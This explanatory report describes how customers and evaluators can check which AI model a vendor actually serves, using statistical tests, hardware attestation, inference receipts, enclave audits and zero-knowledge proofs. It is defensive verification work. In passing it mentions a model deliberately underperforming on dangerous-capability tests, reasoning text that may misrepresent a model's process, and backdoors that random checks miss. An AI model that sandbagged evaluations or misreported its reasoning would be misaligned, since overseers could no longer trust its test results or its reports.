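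*DiFR* (2025) describes two versions of this check. Token-DiFR uses only the output text and a shared seed, and it reliably detects a wrongly configured model when given 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. The hospital could therefore use it to check a batch of replies, but not to confirm that one particular summary came from the right model. Activation-DiFR also compares the model's activations, the values it computes while producing an answer. It can detect a slight quantization error from a single token, without a shared seed, but the provider has to supply the extra data.

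Weights that the vendor keeps secret need another arrangement. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a prototype in which the vendor does the recomputing under supervision:

1. The vendor publishes a hash of its base model.
2. While the model runs, the vendor saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers and sends the customer their hashes.
3. Later, the customer picks some blocks to audit, and the vendor can't know in advance which.
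4. A trusted execution environment on the vendor's side recomputes those blocks from the real weights and reports whether the results match, within a tolerance for rounding.

The weights never leave the vendor, and each block is small enough to fit in the protected memory. If the vendor had run a different model, a check of any block should fail. If only one block in ten had been changed, a single random check would miss the change 90% of the time, but 20 independent checks would catch it about 88% of the time. As with other hardware evidence, the customer still has to trust the chip and the source of the hash.

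### What would help with a closed model

Gao and colleagues could test Llama endpoints because Meta had published the weights. For closed models, Miao and colleagues trusted the official API as their reference. But the official API is what the hospital needs to check. If the vendor had served a compressed model to everybody since launch, the reference and the sample would both come from that model, and the test would pass.

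The hospital only needs to know whether the model is the one the evaluator examined, and the evaluator could check this without the vendor's help. On the day of the test, they would collect 1,000 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, which would cost less than a dollar at the prices in Miao and colleagues' study. Afterwards, they would repeat a short version from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

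For such a check, the evaluator would have to add prompts that should trigger the filter protecting patients' details and count the refusals, because asking a model to pick a colour does not test that filter. By the formula above, detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% takes about 430 queries on each occasion. Monthly tests at the 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes, so the evaluator should use a stricter threshold or repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

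The vendor could make the results much easier to interpret by using fixed version names and announcing changes. A version name would have to cover the system prompt, filters and numerical precision as well as the weights, since most of these affect the test results. Without change notices, the hospital can't tell a routine update from a substitution. If the vendor announced every change, including hardware changes, an unannounced shift in the results would be a reason to investigate.

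Reference samples held by a third party would help when the evaluator tested a pre-release version or used different settings. The vendor would run the release version under the evaluator's supervision and deposit several thousand answers with the evaluator, without sharing the weights with anyone outside. The sample would be only as trustworthy as the supervision, and hardware evidence of what had been loaded would strengthen it.

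Log-probabilities would cut the cost of monitoring and let outsiders detect smaller changes. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used needs them for only one token of one fixed prompt, so the vendor would not have to offer them on every request. This limited access would probably reveal much less about the model than unrestricted access.

Sampling seeds would help fewer people. A hospital can't recompute an output without the model's weights, so seeds would mainly help an evaluator or regulator who can run a verified copy of the model on the vendor's premises.

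## How does hardware attestation work, and what does it prove?

In hardware attestation, a processor gives an outsider a signed report on the software it has loaded. The hospital could check this report before sending a patient record, whereas the statistical tests first need many answers from the model. A valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular hash, and that only this software can decrypt what the hospital sends. The report identifies the model only if the software also hashes the weights it loads, and it cannot show whether the software or the model is good.

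Companies mostly sell these systems as a privacy feature, because the systems stop the vendor and the host from reading customers' data. A system can protect that data well even if the customer can't tell which model is answering.

### One attested request

The steps below show how a request could reach a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. They mostly follow *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs.

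1. The enclave starts. The chip hashes each piece of software as it loads, from the boot code to the program that runs the model, and folds the hash into a register: new value = H(old value ‖ H(piece)). H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The operator can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a change to any piece changes the final result.
2. The program creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the enclave's protected memory.
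3. The program fetches the weights, which the host stores in encrypted form. A key server checks a report from the enclave and only then releases the key that decrypts them.
4. The hospital's software sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs a report containing the register values and a hash of the nonce and the enclave's public key.
6. A verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's own key, that the nonce is the right one, and that the register values match the reference values.
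7. The hospital's software encrypts the patient record with the enclave's public key and sends it. Whoever runs the machine can pass the record along but can't read it.

The signed report has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise, the host could forward a genuine enclave report, attach its own key, and read whatever the hospital sent. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes how to do this on Intel's TDX, a TEE whose report has only 64 bytes free for this purpose. The software fills them with a hash of seven inputs, including the nonce and the enclave's public keys. The verifier recomputes the hash and rejects the report if the two hashes don't match.

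Verifiers need to check more than whether the signature is genuine, because a chip can also sign a report for an enclave in debug mode, which lets the operator look inside, or for one on a platform with a known flaw. Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to reject both in production. Prem, one of the small hosts that already offer attestation, has the customer's software check that the evidence is authentic and fresh, that the chip's configuration is acceptable, and that the measurements belong to an approved release before it sends a request. The customer can turn off all these checks with one setting and still send requests.

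The hospital wouldn't get a new hardware report with every summary. Prem reuses a successful check for 30 seconds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at startup.

Vendors have their own reason to want the third step, because it lets them run a model on another company's machines without showing that company the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes this arrangement for proprietary models, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends it for customers who want to run such a model in their own data centre. A vendor that already protects its weights this way has built much of what the hospital needs.

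### Why the GPU needs its own report

The report in the steps above comes from the main processor, the CPU. A large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. If only the CPU is protected, the patient record and the weights travel from the enclave to the GPU in readable form, and the operator may be able to read the GPU's memory through its debugging features.

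NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode and their own signing key, which NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. The GPU signs a report on its own state, and NVIDIA's verification service checks it together with the CPU's measurements. The CPU's report is still needed in this arrangement because the program that decrypts the record runs on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the GPU can decrypt the data, so the CPU just passes encrypted data along and needs no enclave.

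A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report could still come from different machines. A dishonest host might pair a CPU report from the server handling the request with a GPU report from a protected chip elsewhere, and run the model on an ordinary GPU. Prem guards against this by deriving the GPU's challenge from the CPU's report, so that the GPU's signature covers both. If several GPUs serve the model, the verifier accepts or rejects them as a set, and it rejects any set that lists the same GPU twice. But GPU evidence is optional in Prem's format, so a buyer should insist on it.

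Large models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the links between GPUs also need protection. NVIDIA encrypts these links among up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links out of their design. A model spread over more than eight GPUs would need other protection for the connections between groups of GPUs.

### From a hash to a known model

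In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the enclave is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so the chip's measurement of the loader is the same whichever weights it loads. A hospital that checked only this measurement would know that its record was private, but not whether the vendor had replaced the model with a cheaper one.

To close the gap, the loader has to hash the weights and include the hash in a statement it signs. The evaluator could then test the model through an attested connection and record the hash. If the hospital sees the same hash six months later, it knows that the same weights are in use, even though neither the hospital nor the evaluator has seen them. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, since the only way to recover them from it is to guess the whole file.

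All of this depends on the loader reporting the right hash. Someone could write a loader that loads a small model and reports the hash of a large one, and the chip would still sign an accurate measurement of that loader. So somebody the hospital trusts has to read the loader's source code and confirm that it hashes the weights it uses.

They also have to confirm that the program in the enclave came from that source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to do this:

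- The developers make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file and can compare hashes.
- An analyst compares the finished program with the source code, using specialised tools.
- Everybody uses a program that an independent party has built and vouched for.

If the source code is open, the hospital's own experts can read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also allow for source code shared only between the vendor and the host. The hospital would then have to rely on one of them or on an evaluator with access.

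The evaluator can then publish the approved hashes as reference values. These need to come from a source other than the software being checked. Phala, another small host, includes the address and version of its source code in each report, but the running software supplies those labels itself. Phala therefore tells customers not to rely on them and to compare the measured hash with a list they obtained independently. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes public logs of signed reports and code changes, which let an auditor check later what was running on a given day.

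Reference values also have to expire. If a loader has a security flaw, an attacker can start the old version and get a genuine report, which customers' software will accept as long as the loader's hash is still on the approved list. Every software update also produces a new hash, and someone must review the update before customers' software will accept it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges of these systems (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). A vendor that changes its serving software every few days would need either a reviewer who can keep up or a small loader that rarely changes.

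Model signing is a simpler practice that can complement hardware attestation. The developer hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Anyone who receives the files can then check that nobody has altered them. The hospital never receives a closed model's files, so the loader would have to check them against the manifest and stop if they didn't match. The evaluator could sign the same manifest to record which weights it tested. These signatures show who approved a model, but hardware evidence is needed to show that the approved model is the one loaded on the machine.

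A correct hash of the weights can miss changes to the model. A program may reduce the precision of the weights after loading them, which leaves the hash of the stored file unchanged. Using a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, would also leave this hash unchanged. Tsyrulnikov's draft allows a manifest to cover the tokenizer and configuration files. However, hashes will reveal a change of precision at run time only if the change requires different software or a different configuration file, and the hashes cover both.

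### What an inference receipt contains

An inference receipt is a signed record that ties one output to its input, the model and the environment that produced it. Tsyrulnikov's draft defines one with 16 required fields and two optional ones. He sorts them by whether anyone outside the enclave can confirm them:

| Fields | Can an outsider confirm them? |
|---|---|
| Issuer, time, receipt number | No, they rest on the signer's word |
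| Format identifier | Only that it has the expected fixed value |
| Nonce (optional) | Only the party that chose it |
| Model name, model version | No, the operator chooses these labels |
| Model hash, and the method of hashing (optional) | The hash, by comparison with a known good one |
| Request hash, response hash | Yes, by anyone who kept the request and the reply |
| Hash of the chip's report, enclave measurements | Yes, by getting the chip's report and comparing |
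| Policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode | No |

The program signs the receipt with a key it generated inside the enclave. The receipt counts as hardware evidence only if the chip's report includes that key and the program uses the key for nothing else.

A receipt would help in the dispute over a faulty summary, which Anthropic's signatures on reasoning could not settle. The auditor would need the receipt, the saved request and reply, the chip's report and a reference hash for the model. With these, they could check the signature without sending anything to the vendor.

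The request and response hashes identify the texts the receipt refers to, but they don't prove that the model produced the reply. The auditor has to rely on the enclave's software for that, and therefore on whoever reviewed it. The chip's report usually dates from when the software started, so it can't confirm when the model wrote this summary. The draft also covers only the CPU, and Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

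The hospital would also find that the draft has no separate field for the system prompt or for the filters that protect patients' details. The evidence covers these only if they are part of the measured software or the files used to compute the model hash. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could hash the system prompt and any retrieved documents separately.

A set of receipts also can't show that none are missing. The sequence number should rise by one with each receipt, but it resets whenever the software restarts, and a program designed to deceive can write any number. A regulator investigating an incident would need a separate log from which the vendor can't omit entries.

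The draft is a proposal by one person, Tsyrulnikov, who works for a company called Cyntrisec. The July 2026 version expires on 6 January 2027 and supports only two kinds of enclave, Amazon's Nitro and Intel's TDX. In August 2026 OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing for AI, announced a competing format called TRACE, developed with AMD, Intel and others and contributed to the Linux Foundation. TRACE is meant to record which software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an AI agent used. The announcement is a press release, so it is better evidence of what the companies intend than of how well TRACE works.

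### Designs and products

The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposes a design and does not describe how Claude runs. It is useful because it assumes that the vendor, the host and the customer all distrust each other. One of its hardest choices is where to keep the key that decrypts the weights. The host's key service is the most convenient place, but someone who takes over the vendor's cloud account could then edit the access rules and decrypt the model. Keeping the key inside the enclave avoids this but is harder to build. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of this kind on standard hardware, objects that Anthropic published only a high-level overview and nothing others could deploy.

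Apple and Google run such systems for the public. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles Siri requests that are too demanding for the device. Apple publishes the measurement of each software release in a public log, and an iPhone sends its request only to machines whose measurement is in that log. The phone therefore does the hospital's checking automatically, using a list that researchers can inspect. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, also relies on TEEs, but *OpenPcc* criticises it as hard to verify because the source is closed and outsiders have no copy of the program to examine. Without the source code or a copy of the program, an outsider can confirm that the software hasn't changed but can learn little about what it does.

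*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts Meta as a third company with a private cloud in production. It argues that none of the three offers the guarantee of end-to-end encryption between two people, because users still have to trust the chip maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells access to its own models, documents attestation for customers of its Model Vault Encrypted product. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the method depends on the chip. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side appraises the evidence directly (the background-check model). On Intel machines, an Intel service appraises the evidence and issues a result (the passport model). Cohere supplies the customer-side program, so a cautious customer would also want an independent review of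 it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported on 16 September that Cohere also plans to open-source the whole serving system so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes encrypted prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes the test as a closed alpha with no date for a wider launch. According to the Chinese site IT之家 (IT Home), OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works or what it will cost. It is therefore unclear whether customers will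 be able to verify which weights produced their answers, or only that OpenAI couldn't read their data.

Even for privacy alone, attestation would give customers a different kind of evidence. OpenAI already offers some API customers Zero Data Retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls "a clear promise" not to keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing. Customers have to trust OpenAI to keep that promise, whereas a good attested system would let them check what the software was able to store.

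For the other large vendors, the best evidence is still Ansari's May survey, which found no hardware attestation in their model APIs. OpenAI's API had none then either, but the company had started testing it by November, so a buyer should ask the other vendors again.

Prem's and Phala's documentation describes what they offer but doesn't establish that their systems are secure. In November 2026 Miller described a campaign by the security researcher HD Moore, who planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The gateway OpenRouter then disconnected three hosts, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. The disconnection doesn't prove that anybody broke into an enclave, because a prompt can leak from several places along its route, but it does suggest that customers need to examine the whole route.

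### What it costs in speed

NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell GPUs run models in confidential mode at up to 98% of their normal performance. At that rate, a host would need about 2% more GPUs to serve the same customers. Because NVIDIA sells the chips and 98% is the best result, a vendor should measure its own workload before deciding whether the mode costs too much.

NVIDIA names two sources of delay. For language models, the larger one is usually the extra time it takes the CPU to hand the GPU each piece of work, which slows small pieces proportionally more. If this added 0.02 milliseconds, a piece of work that normally takes 1 millisecond would run at 98% of normal speed (1/1.02), but one that takes 0.1 milliseconds would run at 83% (0.1/0.12). Serving software can reduce the loss by giving the GPU more to do each time. The other source is the encrypted link between the CPU and GPU, which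 carries less data per second than an ordinary link. This matters most when a task moves large inputs to the GPU.

Checking the report only at startup adds no delay to each reply. The supply of confidential computing capacity may be a bigger obstacle for now than speed. OpenAI's project lead for Private Inference said the company was still acquiring this capacity to expand the test.

### What a valid report leaves unproved

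A valid report doesn't show that the model is safe, so the hospital still relies on the evaluator for that. It also doesn't rule out ordinary software bugs. NVIDIA states that confidential containers, its recommended way of packaging programs for enclaves, don't protect against vulnerabilities in the application itself. A flaw in the loader might let an attacker read patient records from inside the enclave while every signature remained valid.

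The report also doesn't prove that all traffic goes through the enclave. The hospital can be fairly confident that its own request does, since only the enclave holds the key to decrypt it. But the program inside could pass the record on to an unprotected machine, and only someone who has read the program would know. Phala's endpoint, for example, attests the gateway, and the customer has to look in a separate receipt and session record for the check on the model behind it. A vendor could also serve hospitals from attested machines and everyone else from ordinary ones, and a regulator couldn't detect this from valid reports, however many it collected.

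Attestation also assumes that chip makers are honest and keep their signing keys secure. A manufacturer that signed false reports, or anyone who obtained its keys, could make any software look approved. The hospital has to trust the makers of both the CPU and the GPU if both handle its data in readable form. Sometimes the manufacturer also checks the reports. NVIDIA runs a service that verifies its own GPUs, and Intel appraises the evidence from Intel chips for Cohere's customers. A verifier run by someone else would catch errors in the manufacturer's checking, but it would still have to accept the manufacturer's keys.

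Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the protections of current TEEs. Intel and AMD have responded that these features are not designed to resist such physical attacks. Attestation therefore protects the hospital better against a host's remote administrator than against someone who can open the server. If the vendor owns the data centre, the company whose claims the hospital wants to check has that physical access. Running the model on a separate host's machines would help, because the vendor would then need the host's cooperation to tamper with the hardware.

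## Can a test result be proved without revealing the model?

A test result can be proved without revealing the model if the vendor and the evaluator put the model and the test questions into the same enclave, which runs the test without showing either side the other's files. Google and several partners did this with a commercial model in 2026, although the evaluators had to trust some of Google's software. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that particular weights produced an answer, without relying on a chip maker. Generating the proof takes dozens of times as much computing as generating the answer, and it doesn't hide the questions from the vendor.

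The hospital's evaluator might have a list of prompts designed to make a model disclose one patient's details to another. If the evaluator sends them through the vendor's API, the prompts could end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, and the next model might pass because it had memorised the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines instead, but vendors won't hand over the weights of their best models. Both sides could give their files to a third party, as *TRUCE* (2024) describes, but they would have to trust that party with everything.

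### Running the test in an enclave

*Attestable Audits* describes a protocol for an auditor and a vendor who don't trust each other. The vendor never sees the test, so the auditor first agrees with a regulator on the test code and questions.

1. An enclave starts from published software, and both sides check its attestation report before they send anything.
2. The vendor uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
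3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model or the test code from interfering with the software that measures them.
4. The enclave signs a statement that links the overall result to hashes of the model and the test. It publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

Releasing only one overall result also protects the vendor, because test code with unlimited output might leak the weights.

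The hospital would then use the model in another enclave, which fetches the test record from the log, hashes the model the vendor loads, and shuts down if the hashes don't match. Each reply comes with an inference receipt that also includes the model's test score.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on four CPU cores, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same compressed model on four cores without an enclave produced 2.04 tokens per second and cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. The enclave slowed the model by about 10%. The cost more than doubled, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine with spare cores for the host system.

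An ordinary GPU ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens per second for $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The paper says the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but its own prices give that ratio for CPUs without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. The paper estimates that a version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. NVIDIA's more recent figure of up to 98% of normal speed suggests the overhead could be much lower.

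The protocol can also test a compressed version of the model, but if the hospital uses the full model, it needs a score for that one. In an optional first stage, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the two versions' hashes. This proves where the compressed model came from, but the two versions may behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though a difference in context size may explain part of the gap.

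Repeating the audit on several makes of chip would give the public more confidence in the result, because a cheat would have to break all of them to forge every result. But it would also make the model's weights and the test questions more likely to leak, since breaking one enclave is enough to expose them.

### Trials with real organisations

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions. Both were public stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test used only five rows of the biology dataset, according to Trask and colleagues. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in the secure enclave. Anthropic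 could read the evaluation code but not the questions, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. The trial showed that a company and a government body could share control of a test, but because nothing secret was at stake, it couldn't show whether a vendor would trust the method with valuable weights.

In a trial reported by Trask and colleagues, Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

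Each side in such a test has to run code that it may not want to show the other. But if that code is hidden, Google's could copy the prompts out of the enclave, and an evaluator's could copy the weights. OpenMined's software lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two arrays, that can't send data anywhere.

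This didn't fully work for Gemini because it relies on Google's unpublished functions. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from source and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report, so Google was vendor, host and verifier. The arrangement should prevent prompts from accidentally leaking into training data, but it offers much weaker protection against a vendor that wants to see them.

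The trial also didn't produce a score that the public can check. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves, so the enclave could at most prove which answers the model gave. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, publish neither the score nor the number of prompts. They cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the overhead and don't report their own measurement. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

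### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let the hospital check a reply without trusting a chip maker or the owner of the machine. It takes four steps:

1. Commit: the vendor publishes a short string computed from the weights *W*. The string fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. Compute: the vendor runs the model, *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*), where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed for any random draws and *y* the reply.
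3. Prove: the vendor's software expresses the computation as equations and builds a proof that some set of weights matching the commitment satisfies all of them.
4. Verify: anyone who has the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check it without the weights.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the vendor claims that *AB* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*². For *n* = 5,000, that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. *Sable*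 (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which *p* is about two billion. The system uses a related method, called sumcheck, which works on committed values, so the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

Proofs require exact arithmetic, but rounding varies in ordinary inference. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a somewhat less accurate version that uses only whole numbers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. It scores 81.8% on a set of exam questions, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, against 88.6%. A vendor would have to serve this version to customers, and the evaluator would have to test it.

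Until recently, proofs were practical only for small models. According to Solberg, the system presented in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) produces a proof for GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B in a comparison published in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called such proofs infeasible for large models.

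By November, Sable and FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its academic and industry partners, had proved inference by much larger models. The figures below come from Solberg and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: about 32 billion weights |
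| Text per proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable. Anthropic measured FlashProve against vLLM, a widely used serving program, while Solberg measured Sable against his own program for the whole-number model. The proofs also cover different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token text, and an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, including the random draws and where the model stopped.

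Sable isn't suitable for a closed model, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, and its commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly. The software that creates the proofs hasn't been formally verified. An error in it shouldn't make a false proof pass a sound verifier, but it could expose the weights. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

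At these costs, a vendor could prove a benchmark result but not every reply. Solberg puts the price of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 test questions of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. For everyday use, the hospital could ask for proofs of replies it picks at random after receiving them. If the vendor proved one reply in 100 at FlashProve's overhead, its GPU time would rise by 72% to 94%.

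These proofs don't keep the test secret from the vendor, which sees every question because it runs the model and builds the proof. The evaluator would need new questions each time, or the vendor would have to run the prover in an enclave.

A vendor's hidden system prompt adds another difficulty because the proof has to cover the prompt without showing it to the customer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims to do this without changing how the vendor serves the model. Its main reported proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The argument that the faster version of its method hides everything it should is still incomplete.

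### Checking selected parts

In the method by Jin and colleagues, an enclave recomputes randomly chosen blocks of layers, which takes far less computation than a full proof. The method also covers fine-tuning, for example if the hospital pays the vendor to adapt a model to the hospital's notes. The vendor trains at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs, committing to hashes of its records along the way.

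The records divide the training run into a grid, with groups of layers along one side and groups of training steps along the other. At the edges of each block, the vendor saves the weights, the activations and the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Each block starts from values that its neighbours produced, so the records form a chain back to the published hash of the base model and the hospital's data.

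If a run has *N* blocks, the vendor has tampered with *k* of them and the hospital checks *m* at random, the probability of missing all the tampering is

P(miss) = C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One test run, on Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 training examples, had 128 blocks. If the vendor had skipped a quarter of the steps to save money, 32 blocks would be wrong, and checking seven would reveal it 87% of the time. Each check took 48 seconds in the enclave, plus up to 15 seconds of preparation, so seven would take about seven minutes. But a change confined to one block would escape half the time even if the hospital checked 64 blocks. Random checks are therefore a good defence against a vendor that cuts corners and a poor one against somebody who plants a small backdoor.

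Record-keeping slowed fine-tuning by 18% to 36% on the Llama model and 11% to 28% on Qwen3-14B, and took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 examples. For ordinary replies, it slowed the two models by 4% to 15% and took about 1 to 4 megabytes per request, so a million patient summaries would take up one to four terabytes. For these replies, an enclave needed 6 to 27 seconds to check a block.

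These figures may understate the resources needed to check replies. Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors in their default 16-bit numbers could hide a deliberate change to a reply. They recommend checking replies with numbers of at least 32 bits, which need at least twice the memory.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a way to spot-check replies without an enclave. The vendor commits to all the intermediate values, which took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, then reveals those along a chosen path through the network. The checker needs about 12 milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the weights, so the method suits open models better than closed ones. With either kind of spot check, the vendor still sees the test questions.

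### What a proved score leaves open

Proving that a model scored 51.4% doesn't show that the test was relevant. *Attestable Audits* lists MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, among its AI safety benchmarks, but an exam score wouldn't show the hospital whether the model discloses patients' details. Secret questions are harder for outsiders to criticise, so someone independent of the vendor and the evaluator should review them. Even with good questions, the score may mislead if a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous skills, because the enclave would sign the low score like any other.

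A vendor can also choose which genuine score to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best. Suppose 27 equally good versions each take a 500-question test and answer half the questions correctly on average. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 4.5 percentage points above that average by luck alone. A public log would reveal this selection only if it listed every run.

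The hospital also has to know that the tested model is the one in service. After the Gemini trial, nothing public linked the model in the enclave to the one behind Google's API. The second enclave in *Attestable Audits* would confirm that the weights in service are the ones tested, and ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* lists this check as a use for Anthropic's system. The check would not show whether the filters the evaluator tested are switched on.

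## What access do outside evaluators need, and what do they get?

Outside evaluators need enough access to find problems that the vendor missed or left out of its reports. Until recently, most got a few days with a nearly finished model, which they could prompt but not look inside. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations study its models during training, with access to internal records and some of its staff. That is far more than evaluators usually had, but less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

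How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. The hospital's evaluator could use an ordinary customer account to measure how often a model invents a diagnosis. They would need more access to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions, or whether the vendor's staff had seen it disclose patients' details and decided that the filter would be enough to prevent this.

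### What each kind of access makes possible

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three types. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as log-probabilities. White-box access adds everything else, including the ability to retrain the model.

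The results of black-box tests depend on whether the safeguards are on. Suppose the hospital's model would disclose a patient's details in 30% of attempts, and a filter catches 99% of those disclosures. An evaluator with an ordinary account would see a disclosure in only 0.3% of attempts, and would have a 55% chance of seeing none in 200 attempts. With the filter off, they would expect to see about 60, and would know that patients' privacy depends almost entirely on the filter. Vendors can also supply a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse requests, which helps evaluators estimate the most harm the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards.

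When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, the text of its reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it lacks the skill, refused, or didn't really try. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give ordinary customers at most a summary of that text, so evaluators need a separate arrangement to see it in full. Even the full text may misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

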